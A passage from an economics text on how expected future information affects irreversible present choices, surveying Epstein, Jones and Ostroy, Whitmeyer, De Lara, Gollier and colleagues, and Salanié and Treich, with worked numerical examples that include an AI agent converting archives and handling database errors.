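The firm's beliefs affect its hiring only through the expected price, so the marginal later value of capital is a function of that price. The theorem's conclusion depends on whether this function is convex or concave. Its curvature is a third derivative of the profit function, taken once with respect to capital and twice with respect to the price, and ordinary assumptions about production do not determine its sign.

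Suppose output is K^(1/4) × L^(1/2), where K is capital and L is labor. With the best choice of labor, the later value of an extra unit of capital is proportional to the square of the price the firm expects when it hires, and the square is a convex function. Let the price be 1 or 3 with equal chances. A firm with no signal expects a price of 2, so the square is 4. For a firm that will know the price when it hires, the average square is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The best capital order is about 56 percent larger for the firm that will know the price, because it will hire many workers if the price is high, and capital is worth more with more workers to use it.

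The opposite can happen if labor is a close substitute for capital. The firm can then order less capital and rely on labor, which it chooses after seeing the signal. For a standard family of production functions, Epstein takes the threshold from earlier work by Richard Hartman. Better information lowers the capital order if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1/(1 − μ), and raises it if the elasticity is below. Here μ, which is less than 1, measures returns to scale, so doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^μ. With μ = 0.75, the threshold is 4.

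It is not obvious which of these responses counts as caution. Narain and colleagues argue that the cautious choice leaves the firm the widest range of possible output. That is a small capital stock when substitution is easy and a large one when it is hard, so the firm always moves toward flexibility as the signal improves. They conclude that the irreversibility effect holds in this problem. But their conclusion requires the meaning of "flexible" to change with the production function, so the reader has to analyze the firm before knowing which capital stock is the cautious choice.

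Salanié and Treich draw nearly the opposite lesson. In the class of problems where they can determine the direction of the effect, better information favors present actions that increase the loss from a later mistake. An agent that expects to be well informed expects to make fewer mistakes, so it can accept a larger loss from each. In the numerical example, a large capital stock raises the cost of hiring the wrong number of workers, and the firm that expects to know the price buys more capital. Similarly, an AI agent that expects an informative evaluation next week might make a permanent investment today in machines that are worthwhile only if it then converts the right share of the archive.

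### Less uncertainty and earlier information

The saving and capital problems are Epstein's evidence that two improvements, earlier information and a smaller initial risk, can affect the present action differently.

With no signal, the consumer with α = 2 saves 71.1 percent of its wealth. Telling it the return before its second choice lowers this to 70.3 percent, and replacing the random return with a certain one of the same average lowers it to 62.8 percent. For the firm, learning the price earlier and making the price certain have opposite effects. Learning an uncertain price before hiring instead of after raises its capital order by 56 percent. But when the firm will know the price before hiring, it orders 36 percent less capital if the price is certain to be 2 than if it is equally likely to be 1 or 3.

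Even within one problem, the effect of initial uncertainty depends on when the agent will learn. If the firm gets no signal before hiring, only the average price matters, so a smaller spread around that average does not change its order. Epstein found that the effect of a smaller initial risk has no fixed direction for a consumer who will know the return before the second choice, when α is between 0 and 1/2.

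Baker's *Increasing Risk and Increasing Informativeness* (2006) shows that when the payoff is separable in the random variable, one calculation gives an agent's response both to a change in risk and to a coming evaluation. In other problems, the first response is a poor guide to the second. If a language model converts fewer records after reading that the new format is riskier than it thought, we cannot infer that it would also convert fewer after learning that the engineers will test the format next week.

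## The condition on the difference of two convex functions

Epstein's theorem concerns small changes in the present action. Jones and Ostroy's *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (1984) uses a method that can compare any two present actions directly, however far apart they are. The paper relates the value of flexibility to the amount of information an agent expects, and treats flexibility as important both for holding liquid assets and for delaying irreversible investment. The method leads to a condition on the difference of two convex functions. This condition often fails, even when the cautious action leaves the agent every option that the bold one does and more.

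### The value of information as part of the objective

Let V(a, Y) be the expected utility of an agent that takes present action a and then makes the best use of signal Y. If Y′ is a less informative signal, then

V(a, Y) = V(a, Y′) + [V(a, Y) − V(a, Y′)].

The term in brackets is the value of the extra information to an agent that has already taken action a. The better-informed agent therefore maximizes the less-informed agent's objective plus this value, and both depend on a.

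For example, when the agent could convert any proportion of the archive, its best choice was to convert 60 percent today if no evaluation was coming and 40 percent if the 80 percent evaluation was coming.

| Share converted today | Expected utility with no evaluation | Value of the 80 percent evaluation | Expected utility with the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | −0.085 | 0.035 | −0.050 |
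| 60 percent | −0.070 | 0.010 | −0.060 |

Without the evaluation, converting only 40 percent lowers the agent's payoff by 0.015. But the evaluation is worth 0.025 more after that start, so an agent that expects the evaluation converts only 40 percent.

If the value of the extra information falls as the present action rises, better information cannot raise the best action. Any action higher than the less-informed agent's best one gives a lower V(a, Y′) and also makes the extra information less valuable, so it is worse for the better-informed agent too. This argument applies to all-or-nothing choices as well as to choices of degree.

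The argument doesn't require one signal to be more informative than the other, either. *Precautionary Effect and Variations of the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2009) uses it to compare signals that Blackwell's ordering cannot rank, and illustrates it with DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economics of climate change. But such a comparison requires calculating how the difference in value between those particular signals varies with the action.

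### From the value of information to curvature

A guarantee that covers every signal needs a property of the decision problem alone. Take one cautious and one bold action, and let D(p) be the later value function after the cautious action minus the one after the bold action:

D(p) = J(cautious, p) − J(bold, p).

After the cautious action, the value of the extra information is the average of J(cautious, p) over the posteriors from Y, minus its average over the posteriors from Y′. After the bold action, the value is the same difference with J(bold, p) in place of J(cautious, p). Subtracting the bold value from the cautious value leaves the average of D over the posteriors from Y, minus its average over the posteriors from Y′. Because Y is more informative than Y′, any convex function has at least as high an average over the posteriors from Y. So if D is convex, the extra information is worth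 at least as much after the cautious action as after the bold one, whatever the prior and the signals.

If D is not convex, its graph rises above the straight line between some two of its points. We can choose a prior where this happens and an evaluation that moves the agent's belief to one end of the line or the other. This evaluation is worth more after the bold action than after the cautious one. We can then set the immediate payoff of the bold action so that caution is slightly better without the evaluation and boldness is better with it. So D must be convex if the agent is to be cautious for every prior, signal and immediate payoff.

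Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves for decision problems in general that information is worth at least as much in one problem as in another, for every prior and signal, exactly when the first problem's value function minus the second's is convex. De Lara (2025), in *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, traces this result back to Jones and Ostroy. Epstein's condition is the version of this result for two actions that are very close together.

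Whitmeyer extends the result to agents that buy information. If D is convex, an agent that starts cautiously never needs to buy a strictly less informative signal than it would have bought after a bold start. If there are three or more possible states, it may still buy a signal that is not comparable with the other in Blackwell's ordering. For instance, an agent deciding which of several defects to test for may test for a different one after a cautious start than after a bold one.

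When D is a straight line, information has no effect on the choice between the two actions. Salanié and Treich find this in a variant of Jones and Ostroy's model of why people hold money. An investor chooses a portfolio, learns something about future returns and then rebalances at a cost that depends only on the size of the trades. If the investor can make any trade, the best trade doesn't depend on the initial portfolio. Better information is then worth the same whatever the investor bought at first, so it gives no reason to hold more money. In the original model, the reason to hold money comes from limits on how much of each asset the investor can own, which make the available trades depend on the initial portfolio.

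### Why the condition usually fails

Both later value functions are convex, but subtracting a convex function turns its upward bends into downward ones. The difference is convex only if the cautious function bends upward at least as much as the subtracted function at every belief.

With two states and a limited number of later options, one can check whether D is convex by comparing the kinks in the two J functions. Each J is then made up of straight segments, with a kink wherever the agent would switch options. The change in slope at a kink measures how much the payoffs of the two options differ. D is convex exactly when J(cautious, p) has a kink at every belief where J(bold, p) has one, with at least as large a change in slope. J(cautious, p) may also have kinks at other beliefs.

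In the all-or-nothing case, the bold action leaves only one later option, so J(bold, p) has no kinks and the condition always holds. When the bold action leaves two options, J(bold, p) can have a kink. The condition then fails unless the cautious function also has a kink at the same belief, and there is usually no reason for it to have one.

Whitmeyer describes two similar requirements for any number of states. First, the agent must be at least as responsive to information after the cautious action as after the bold one, so any two beliefs that would lead to different choices after the bold action must also do so after the cautious action. Second, the agent must gain at least as much from telling its options apart after the cautious action as after the bold one.

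An agent can meet the responsiveness requirement and still value information less after a cautious start than after a bold one. Suppose exactly one of two new formats, A and B, is safe. After a bold start, the agent gets 1 for choosing the safe format and 0 for choosing the other, so it switches from B to A when the probability that A is safe passes 0.5. A cautious start also gives it access to repaired versions of both formats, each worth 1.2 if the format is the safe one and 0.9 if it isn't. The agent still switches at 0.5, but a mistake lowers its payoff by only 0.3 instead of 1, so an evaluation is worth less to it.

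### A safe option that favors boldness

A common explanation of the irreversibility effect, that better information makes flexibility more valuable, is incomplete. Flexibility usually means keeping more options open. In the following example, which shows why the explanation is incomplete, the cautious action leaves every option that the bold one leaves, plus another.

Today the agent can either cancel the license for the company's old storage system (the bold action) or renew it (the cautious action). Cancelling saves a fee worth 0.2 but cannot be undone. If the agent cancels, it must move the archive to A or B next week. As before, this is worth 1 if it picks the safe format and 0 otherwise, and each format is equally likely to be the safe one. If the agent renews, it has the same two options next week, but it can also leave the archive in the old system, which is worth 0.8 whichever format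 is safe.

| Probability that A is safe | J after cancelling | J after renewing | D: renewing minus cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | −0.2 |

With no evaluation coming, the agent's belief stays at 0.5, and renewing the license is worth 0.8 while cancelling is worth 0.7. An evaluation that is right 70 percent of the time will move the belief to 0.3 or 0.7. An agent that has cancelled will follow the result, which gives it an expected value of 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. An agent that has renewed will leave the archive in the old system after either result and get 0.8. So an agent that expects the evaluation cancels the license.

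The evaluation is worth 0.2 after cancelling and nothing after renewing. If the agent has kept the old system, that system is the best choice whenever the probability that A is safe lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so a result that leaves the agent's belief in that range has no value. After cancelling, the agent is indifferent between A and B, so even a weak result helps it choose. J therefore has a kink at 0.5 after cancelling but is flat there after renewing.

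A better evaluation does not restore caution. With a perfect one, cancelling is worth 1.2 and renewing is worth 1, because an agent that will know which format is safe has no use for the old system. It would cancel to save any fee, however small, whereas with no evaluation it would renew unless the fee was above 0.3. Keeping a fallback is a natural form of caution, and in this example a good evaluation is a substitute for the fallback.

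The same options can also produce the precautionary effect. Let the prior probability that A is safe be 0.8 and the fee 0.05. With no evaluation, cancelling is worth 0.85 and renewing 0.8. Suppose the engineers run a test that proves A safe half the time and otherwise lowers the probability to 0.6. An agent that has cancelled will choose A either way, so cancelling is still worth 0.85. An agent that has renewed will choose A if the test proves it safe and will otherwise stay with the old system. Renewing is then worth 0.9 on average, so an agent that expects the test renews.

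D is neither convex nor concave here, so the effect of an evaluation depends on the prior and on the evaluation itself. If we knew only that a model would keep more options by waiting, we couldn't predict whether announcing a test would make it wait.

### Which added options make information more valuable

Whitmeyer shows that adding one option makes information at least as valuable as before, for every prior and signal, if and only if the option is "refining". A refining option is strictly the best choice at some belief, and it is at least as good as all the others only at beliefs where one particular existing option was best. It may replace that option at some or all of those beliefs, but it must not replace any other option.

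Whitmeyer's example is a doctor treating an injured hand, which may be sprained, broken without displacement, or broken and displaced. At first the doctor can only do nothing or apply a cast. Adding surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident of a displaced break, is refining and makes diagnostic information at least as valuable as before. Adding a conservative exercise program is different because it partly replaces both existing choices. A doctor who was undecided between doing nothing and applying a cast would have gained from even slight evidence, but once exercises are available, slight evidence is worthless because the doctor will prescribe them anyway.

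The old storage system is like the exercises. It replaces B at beliefs from 0.2 to 0.5 and A at beliefs from 0.5 to 0.8. A refining option would be a faster version of A that is worth 1.3 if A is safe and −0.7 if it isn't. The agent prefers this version to ordinary A when the probability that A is safe is above 0.7, and never prefers it to B at a belief where B was best. Suppose a cautious start keeps the fast version available and a bold start saves 0.05. At a prior of 0.5 with no evaluation, the agent wouldn't use the fast version, so it starts boldly. With an evaluation that is right 90 percent of the time, the cautious start is worth 1 and the bold one 0.95, so the agent starts cautiously.

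De Lara questions whether Whitmeyer's condition is sufficient. His own version also assumes that wherever the new option is at least as good as X, the option it partly replaces, it is at least as good as all the others. He does not see how this assumption relates to refinement, but it follows from refinement. Suppose the new option is strictly best at one belief, and at another it is at least as good as X but worse than some third option. Then it must tie for best somewhere between these two beliefs. That point lies in X's region by refinement, so the new option must tie with X there. But expected utility is linear in beliefs, so an option that is strictly better than X at one end of a segment and at least as good at the other is strictly better everywhere in between. This contradicts the tie, so Whitmeyer's theorem does not need the extra assumption.

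Adding several refining options also makes information more valuable. The converse has exceptions, but Whitmeyer proves that they all depend on exact payoffs. Suppose a cautious start improves both formats, so that choosing the safe one is worth 1.5 instead of 1. Neither improvement would be refining alone, since the improved A would beat the ordinary B at any probability above 0.4. Together they multiply the stakes by 1.5, which makes every evaluation more valuable. But if the improved A is worth 1.6, the agent switches formats at a probability of about 0.484 instead of 0.5, and the condition fails.

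An irreversible act removes options, and Whitmeyer finds that removing options almost never makes information more valuable for every prior and signal. It can do so only if the removal makes no difference at any belief, or if none of the remaining options was uniquely best at any belief before the removal. So when a bold act only removes later options and adds a fixed immediate payoff, better information is usually not guaranteed to favor boldness.

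The license example becomes the rare exception if the old system is worth 1 instead of 0.8. An agent that keeps it never needs to know which format is safe, so information is valuable only if the agent cancels. Better information therefore always favors cancelling.

Caution is guaranteed if each removed option is refining relative to those that remain, because the removal then cannot increase the value of information. The old system does not meet this condition at 0.8 either, so an evaluation could increase or decrease caution.

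### Comparing sets of payoffs

De Lara found a geometric form of the condition in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, which he first circulated in 2009. Each later option is a list of payoffs, one for each state, so with two states it is a point in the plane. In the license example, the first number is the payoff if A is safe and the second is the payoff if B is safe, so A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and the old system is (0.8, 0.8).

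The payoff set of a present action contains a point for each option the action leaves open. We can add every mixture of these points, and every point that is worse in some state and better in none, without changing the agent's best expected utility at any belief. J(a, p) is the support function of this set, which is the highest sum of a point's coordinates weighted by the agent's probabilities.

The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every point that one can get by adding a point of one set to a point of the other. The support function of the sum equals the sum of the two support functions, because one can maximize each part separately. Suppose, then, that the payoff set after the cautious action is the Minkowski sum of the payoff set after the bold action and some third set K. It follows that

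J(cautious, p) = J(bold, p) + the support function of K.

D is therefore the support function of K. Like every support function, it is the highest of a collection of straight lines, so it is convex.

The fast version of A passes this test. Let K contain the points (0, 0) and (0.3, −0.7). Adding (0, 0) to the points for A and B leaves them unchanged. Adding (0.3, −0.7) to A gives (1.3, −0.7), the point for the fast version. Adding it to B gives (0.3, 0.3), which makes no difference because it is worse than an even mixture of A and B.

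One can also test two sets without guessing K. De Lara proves that D is convex exactly when the cautious set can be completely covered by copies of the bold set that are shifted without rotating and lie wholly inside the cautious set. The immediate payoff of the bold action doesn't affect the test, since it only changes where the bold set starts.

In the license example, the copies cannot cover the point for the old system, whose payoffs add up to 1.6. When the bold set contains A and B, the two payoffs at each of its points add up to at most 1. No payoff in the cautious set is above 1, so the bold set can move from there only down or to the left, which lowers these sums.

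The 2009 paper also contains a version of the test that applies directly to the utility function when the later choice b varies continuously. If there is only one such choice, each value of b available after one present action must have a counterpart after the other. A slight increase in b changes utility at each of the two values, and the ratio of these changes must be the same in every state. Few utility functions meet this condition, and De Lara concludes that preferences yielding the effect for all signals belong to a "restricted class".

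De Lara's 2009 results show that better information raises the action if J after the higher action minus J after the lower one is convex. When the higher action is the bold one, as in the archive examples, better information leads to caution if J after the lower action minus J after the higher one is convex.

De Lara also counts the effect as holding when information does not change the present action. This happens if utility is one term for the present action plus another for the later one, and the present action does not restrict later choices, because D is then a straight line. De Lara describes the effect in this case as holding "in a strong sense". This fits his definition, which requires the present action to be no higher with better information, but it gives the agent no reason for additional caution.

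The proportionality test finds points where the difference between two utilities has zero slope. The direction of the effect depends on whether these points are minima or maxima, which must be checked separately. For Epstein's consumer, the higher action, saving more, is the cautious one. The points are minima when α, the consumer's relative risk aversion, is below 1 and maxima when it is above 1. The direction therefore reverses above 1, where better information lowers saving, as Epstein showed. De Lara applies the test to this consumer but assumes that the points are minima, and so concludes that the effect holds without restricting α.

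### Parallel decisions

In his 2025 paper, De Lara worked out what adding sets of payoffs means in terms of decisions, and *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) states the result as a single theorem. Every piece of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another if and only if the first is equivalent to the second plus an independent, parallel decision, with the payoffs of the two added together. Two problems are equivalent if the agent's best expected utility is the same in both at every belief.

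A parallel decision is enough because the agent can choose the best option in each decision separately. The value of information in the combined problem is therefore the sum of its values in the two parts, and its value in the added part cannot be negative.

The proof of the converse starts from the fact that the difference of the two value functions must be convex. Any continuous convex function of beliefs is the upper envelope of linear functions, so the difference is the value function of some decision problem, which serves as the parallel decision.

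De Lara illustrates the theorem with a customer choosing a starter at an unfamiliar restaurant. If the customer will also choose a dessert, which is a second decision, any information about the restaurant is worth at least as much as it was for the starter alone. If the customer must instead choose between a starter and a dessert, the menu is still larger but there is only one decision, and there is no general answer about whether information becomes more valuable.

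The two decisions are "independent" here in the sense that neither choice restricts the other and the total payoff is the sum of their payoffs. Both may still depend on the same unknown fact. The parallel decision makes information about that fact more valuable only if the best choice in the parallel decision depends on what the agent learns.

Whitmeyer's refining options also fit the theorem, although they look like extra items on a single menu. Choosing among ordinary A, fast A and B is equivalent to choosing between A and B and separately deciding whether to accept a bet. The bet adds 0.3 to the agent's payoff if A is safe and subtracts 0.7 if it isn't. The agent would accept it only when the probability that A is safe is above 0.7, and at those beliefs it would choose A anyway.

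We can turn the license example into one where caution is guaranteed by replacing the old system with a parallel decision. The agent must still choose A or B for the archive next week. The company also has a collection of old video recordings, and the bold action becomes deleting them today, which saves storage worth 0.2. If the agent keeps them, next week it can either delete them, for a payoff of 0, or convert them to format A and release them to customers, which gains 1.5 if A is safe and loses 1.5 if A corrupts them.

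At a prior of 0.5, the two examples compare as follows. The bold actions are worth the same in both.

| Accuracy of the evaluation | Bold action: cancel the license or delete the recordings | Cautious action: keep the old system | Cautious action: keep the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 60 percent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 70 percent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 100 percent | 1.2 | 1 | 1.75 |

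With no evaluation, keeping the recordings is worse than deleting them, since releasing them would be an even bet. With the 70 percent evaluation, the agent releases them only after a result in favor of A. This adds 0.3 to its expected payoff, more than the 0.2 it would save by deleting them. As the evaluation improves, the advantage of keeping the recordings over deleting them rises from −0.2 to 0.55, while the advantage of keeping the old system over cancelling its license falls from 0.1 to −0.2. By the theorem, the advantage of keeping the recordings never falls as the signal becomes more informative, whatever the prior.

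The archive that the agent can convert in any proportion has the same structure, although it looks like a single decision. If the agent converts 40 percent today instead of 60, it can still decide later about a fifth of the archive. The benefit of leaving each further record unconverted is linear in the agent's beliefs, so the agent can treat each record in that fifth as a separate yes-or-no decision. The values of these decisions add up to D, apart from the storage benefit that the agent gives up by waiting. In Epstein's farmland problem, each hectare that the planner leaves unpaved is also a separate decision for the next period.

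A bold action can also add a parallel decision. Suppose another company offers to hand over its own archive, and the agent must accept or refuse today. Accepting is irrevocable and reduces the agent's payoff by 0.6. The agent will then choose A or B for that archive too, again for a payoff of 1 if it picks the safe format. With no evaluation coming, accepting is worth 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4 and refusing 0.5, so the agent refuses. With the 70 percent evaluation, accepting is worth 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.8 and refusing 0.7, so the agent accepts. This is an instance of Whitmeyer's result that facing the same decision repeatedly makes information about it more valuable. An irreversible commitment thus becomes more attractive before an evaluation if it gives the agent more decisions in which to use the evaluation's result.

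## Accumulating harm and attitudes to risk

An action can cause harm that accumulates, as well as restrict later choices. Suppose an agent that handles customer requests can use a quick method that leaves small errors in a shared database. Nobody yet knows how much harm each error does, but engineers will report on this next week. Errors made today will add to next week's damage whatever the agent does then. Expecting the report can therefore change how often the agent uses the quick method today, even if it can remove every error later. Whether the agent uses the method more or less depends on its attitude to risk.

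Gollier and colleagues studied harm of this kind to find out whether economics supports the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration's version of the principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Gollier and colleagues asked whether a society that expects scientific progress should restrain itself more today than one that expects none.

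### A model of accumulating harm

Let a be the amount of the harmful activity today and b the amount in the next period. A fraction δ of today's amount persists, so the later stock is δa + b. Each unit of the stock causes damage x, which the agent does not know at first. It sees a signal Y about x before choosing b, and maximizes

u(a) + E[ max over b of E[ v(b − x(δa + b)) | Y ] ].

The function u gives the utility of today's net benefit, and v gives the utility of the later net benefit. Both rise at a decreasing rate. In the database example, a and b are the numbers of requests the agent handles with the quick method, the stock is the errors still in the database, and x is the harm each error causes.

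Suppose at first that b can be negative, meaning that the agent can remove errors. It can then reach any stock C, and its later net benefit is (1 − x)C − δa. For a given C, one more unit of a lowers this benefit by δ, whatever the damage turns out to be. Today's action is therefore like a loan, since the agent gains something now and gives up δ per unit later. The best choice of a depends on the marginal utility v′, the value of one more unit of benefit in the later period. The marginal later value of today's action is −δ times the average of v′ when the agent chooses the best C for its beliefs. By Epstein's theorem, better information leads to caution if this average is convex in beliefs.

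### Wealth and prudence

Information has two opposite effects on the average of v′. One, which Gollier and colleagues call the wealth effect, arises because the agent can build up a large stock if the damage is low and a small one if it is high. This makes the agent better off on average, so it has less reason to hold back for the sake of its future. The strength of the effect depends on absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, which measures how fast marginal utility falls as the agent becomes better off.

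But information also makes the later outcome more variable. After a reassuring signal, the agent takes on a large stock and loses heavily if the signal was wrong. If v′ is convex, this added variability raises the average of v′, so the agent borrows less today. The strength of this effect depends on prudence, P = −v‴/v″, Miles Kimball's measure of how strongly risk in future wealth raises saving.

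When the risk is small, one can write both effects in a single formula. Rearranging the approximation in the paper gives

average of v′ ≈ v′(−δa) × [1 − S + S × P/(2A)],

where S is the square of the mean of 1 − x, divided by the mean of its square. S is convex in beliefs, so a better signal raises its average. The term −S is the wealth effect and S × P/(2A) is the effect of prudence. They cancel when P = 2A. For small risks, then, better information lowers the present action for every prior and pair of signals exactly when prudence is at least twice absolute risk aversion at every level of wealth. If prudence is lower than that everywhere, better information raises the present action.

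Gollier and colleagues prove the same result for damage of any size, provided it can take only two values. The condition P ≥ 2A is stricter than the common assumption that people become less averse to a fixed gamble as they grow richer, which requires only P ≥ A. Under the stricter condition, risk tolerance, 1/A, rises by at least one unit for each extra unit of wealth.

### The HARA class

For risks with more than two possible values, a guarantee also requires a particular form of utility function. The functions with hyperbolic absolute risk aversion, or HARA, are those whose risk tolerance is a straight line in wealth:

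v(w) = [γ/(1 − γ)] × (η + w/γ)^(1−γ).

Here risk tolerance is η + w/γ, so γ is the inverse of its slope. When η = 0, γ is relative risk aversion, the number called α in Epstein's saving example. For this class, Gollier and colleagues find that:

- if γ is between 0 and 1, better information lowers the present action;
- if γ = 1, which gives logarithmic utility, information has no effect;
- if γ is above 1 or below 0, better information raises the present action.

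The proof is short because the later value function splits into two factors, one that depends on a and one, g(p), that depends on beliefs:

J(a, p) = [γ/(1 − γ)] × (η − δa/γ)^(1−γ) × g(p).

J is always convex in beliefs. If γ is between 0 and 1, the factor multiplying g(p) in J is positive, so g must be convex. The marginal later value, −δ × (η − δa/γ)^(−γ) × g(p), is then concave, which is the condition for caution. For other values of γ the factor in J is negative, so g is concave and the conclusion reverses. In De Lara's geometric test, when γ is between 0 and 1, the payoff set after a cautious start is an enlarged copy of the set after a bold start, so copies of the smaller set can cover the larger one.

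For every utility function outside the HARA class, the better signal lowers the present action in some cases and raises it in others. To prove this, Gollier and colleagues consider an agent that will learn which of two damage distributions is true. If the same stock is best under both, the information is useless and cannot change the present action. Slightly altering the distributions makes the information useful, and it can then lower the present action under some alterations and raise it under others, unless risk tolerance is linear, as it is for HARA functions.

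Human preferences do not clearly fall in the cautious range. The paper cites estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, and explaining why shares have earned so much more than bonds would require a value of about 30. With power utility, any value above 1 means that a better signal justifies more of the harmful activity now. Constant absolute risk aversion, another common assumption, is the limit as γ grows without bound, so it has the same implication.

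### What irreversibility adds

Now suppose b cannot be negative, so the agent can stop using the quick method, but the errors it has already made disappear only at their natural rate. Gollier and colleagues prove that when P ≥ 2A, better information still lowers the present action, provided utility is HARA or the risk is small or two-valued. Adding the constraint requires no extra assumptions in these cases, because it gives the agent another reason for restraint.

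They illustrate this with a simulation in which 90 percent of today's amount persists and damage per unit is either 1.15 or 0.8, with equal probability. Both utility functions are (100 + c)^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or the logarithm of 100 + c when γ = 1. The signal's accuracy ranges from 50 percent, which provides no information, to 70 percent. With these parameters, the model gives the following amounts of the activity today.

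| γ | No information | 60 percent, stock removable | 60 percent, stock not removable | 70 percent, stock removable | 70 percent, stock not removable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

For γ = 0.5, the paper reports a fall from 10 to 4 without the constraint and to less than 2 with it. The paper's stated parameters give 2.3 instead of 4, so the constraint adds less than the reported figures suggest. The other results match the stated parameters.

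With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), the wealth and prudence effects cancel, so the whole fall from 5.6 to 4.3 is due to irreversibility. This cancellation may explain why learning has little effect on present policy in several well-known climate models, including William Nordhaus's. Gollier and colleagues point out that many of these models combine logarithmic utility with no binding constraint on later emissions.

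With γ = 2, the two effects conflict. Better information raises the present amount if the agent can remove the stock, while the constraint lowers it. As the signal improves, the constrained amount rises from 2.91 to 3.02 at 57.5 percent accuracy, falls to 3.00 at 60 percent and then rises to 3.12 at 70 percent. A small improvement in the signal can therefore make this agent slightly more or less cautious, depending on how accurate the signal already is.

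In the columns for a removable stock, the stock can fall below zero, although a database cannot contain a negative number of errors. With γ = 0.5 and a 70 percent signal, an agent that receives bad news would choose a stock of about −265 and would profit from it if the damage is high. The unconstrained model helps separate the two effects, but the constrained columns are closer to a real decision.

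### A reserve of unknown size

Prudence can favor less restraint. Eeckhoudt, Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Optimal consumption and the timing of the resolution of uncertainty*, consider a consumer whose income in the last of three periods is uncertain, and who may learn it one period early. They show that, when the interest rate equals the rate at which the consumer discounts the future, the prospect of early news raises first-period consumption if and only if the consumer is prudent.

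The same mathematics applies to an agent that draws on a computing budget of unknown size over three periods. Suppose the budget is equally likely to be 2 or 4 units, and utility is logarithmic with no discounting. The agent should use about 0.77 units in the first period if it will learn the budget's size only in the last period, and 0.85 if it will learn it before the second. With a budget known to be 3, it would use 1. Learning earlier lets the agent spread a shortage over two periods instead of taking it all in the last one, so it needs a smaller reserve.

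Under logarithmic utility, there was no effect when the harm accumulated. The agent with the database responds to good news by taking on more risk, so information increases its later exposure. In the budget problem, the risk is the size of the budget, which the agent cannot change, and information softens the shock.

Even this result depends on the interest rate. Eeckhoudt and colleagues construct a consumer who is prudent but discounts the future heavily, and whose first-period consumption falls from 4.351 to 4.329 when the news will come early. Spreading the risk moves part of it to a period when this consumer is more sensitive to risk.

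### When information justifies more emissions

Accumulating harm can reverse the irreversibility effect even without risk aversion over money. In Ulph and Ulph's simple model of global warming, which meets neither of Epstein's conditions, each period's emissions bring a benefit, and damage grows more than in proportion to total emissions. They also added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model of warming. For most parameter values, they found that present cuts in emissions should be smaller if better information about the damage may arrive.

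A quadratic example shows how this happens. Let emissions of a today and b later bring benefits of a − a²/2 and b − b²/2, and let the damage be x(a + b)²/2, where x is 0 or 4 with equal chances. Later emissions cannot be negative. If no information about x is coming, the best plan is to emit 0.2 in each period, for a total of 0.4. At that total, extra emissions today add to expected damage at a rate of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 per unit.

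Now suppose the planner will learn x before choosing b. If it emits 0.2 today and x turns out to be 4, it will cut later emissions to 0.04. The total will then be 0.24, and one more unit today would add 0.96 to the damage. If x is 0, the extra unit does no harm. The extra unit therefore adds only 0.48 on average, so the planner should emit more than 0.2 today, and the best amount is 1/3.

The constraint binds at that amount, since after bad news the planner would like to take emissions back out of the atmosphere. If it could, it would emit 3/7 (about 0.43) today. Irreversibility therefore lowers present emissions by about 0.1, but information still raises them by 0.13 overall. Similarly, for the agent with the database, today's errors do less harm if the agent will stop making new ones as soon as it learns that errors are harmful.

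The result for quadratic functions does not extend to every model of warming. Salanié and Treich write the benefit of later emissions as G and the damage as x times D. When no constraint binds, better information raises present emissions if the following sum is positive and lowers them if it is negative:

[2(−G″/G′) − G‴/(−G″)] + [2D″/D′ − D‴/D″].

The first bracket is 2A − P again, calculated for the benefit of later emissions. The second is a similar comparison for the damage. The sum is positive for quadratic functions, whose third derivatives are zero. It is zero for suitable logarithmic functions and negative for suitable square-root functions.

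### A condition on the utility function

Salanié and Treich obtained this formula from a general method. Epstein's condition concerns J, which can be calculated only after solving for the best later action. Their two-part condition uses only the utility function U(a, b, x), and it applies when utility is smooth and strictly concave in b and no constraint binds.

1. There must be two functions s(a, b) and M(a, b), which do not depend on the state x, such that U_ab + U_bb × s = M × U_b in every state. The subscripts denote derivatives.
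2. If there are, and b is a single number, better information raises the present action when M + s_b is positive and lowers it when M + s_b is negative. The sign must be the same for all relevant a and b.

The function s is the amount by which the best later action b changes when the present action a rises slightly. The first part requires that if two beliefs lead to the same best b, a small change in a shifts b equally under both. One can then relabel the later options so that the best relabeled option depends only on beliefs and not on a. The second part determines whether a higher a increases the loss from a wrong choice among these relabeled options. If it does, better information favors the higher a, as with the capital order of Epstein's firm.

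In the quadratic emissions example without the constraint, s is −(1 − b)/(1 + a) and M is 1/(1 + a). If the planner emits slightly more today, it will emit less later, by an amount that depends on its beliefs only through b. M + s_b is 2/(1 + a), which is positive, so better information raises present emissions for any prior and any signals.

Every utility function that is linear in x passes the first part, and so do the HARA functions in the model of Gollier and colleagues. But few functions pass, and for the rest the direction of the effect varies from case to case. Salanié and Treich show that this is true even for small changes in belief near a given action. They therefore warn people who run simulations to choose a functional form carefully, because a convenient choice may determine the sign of the result.

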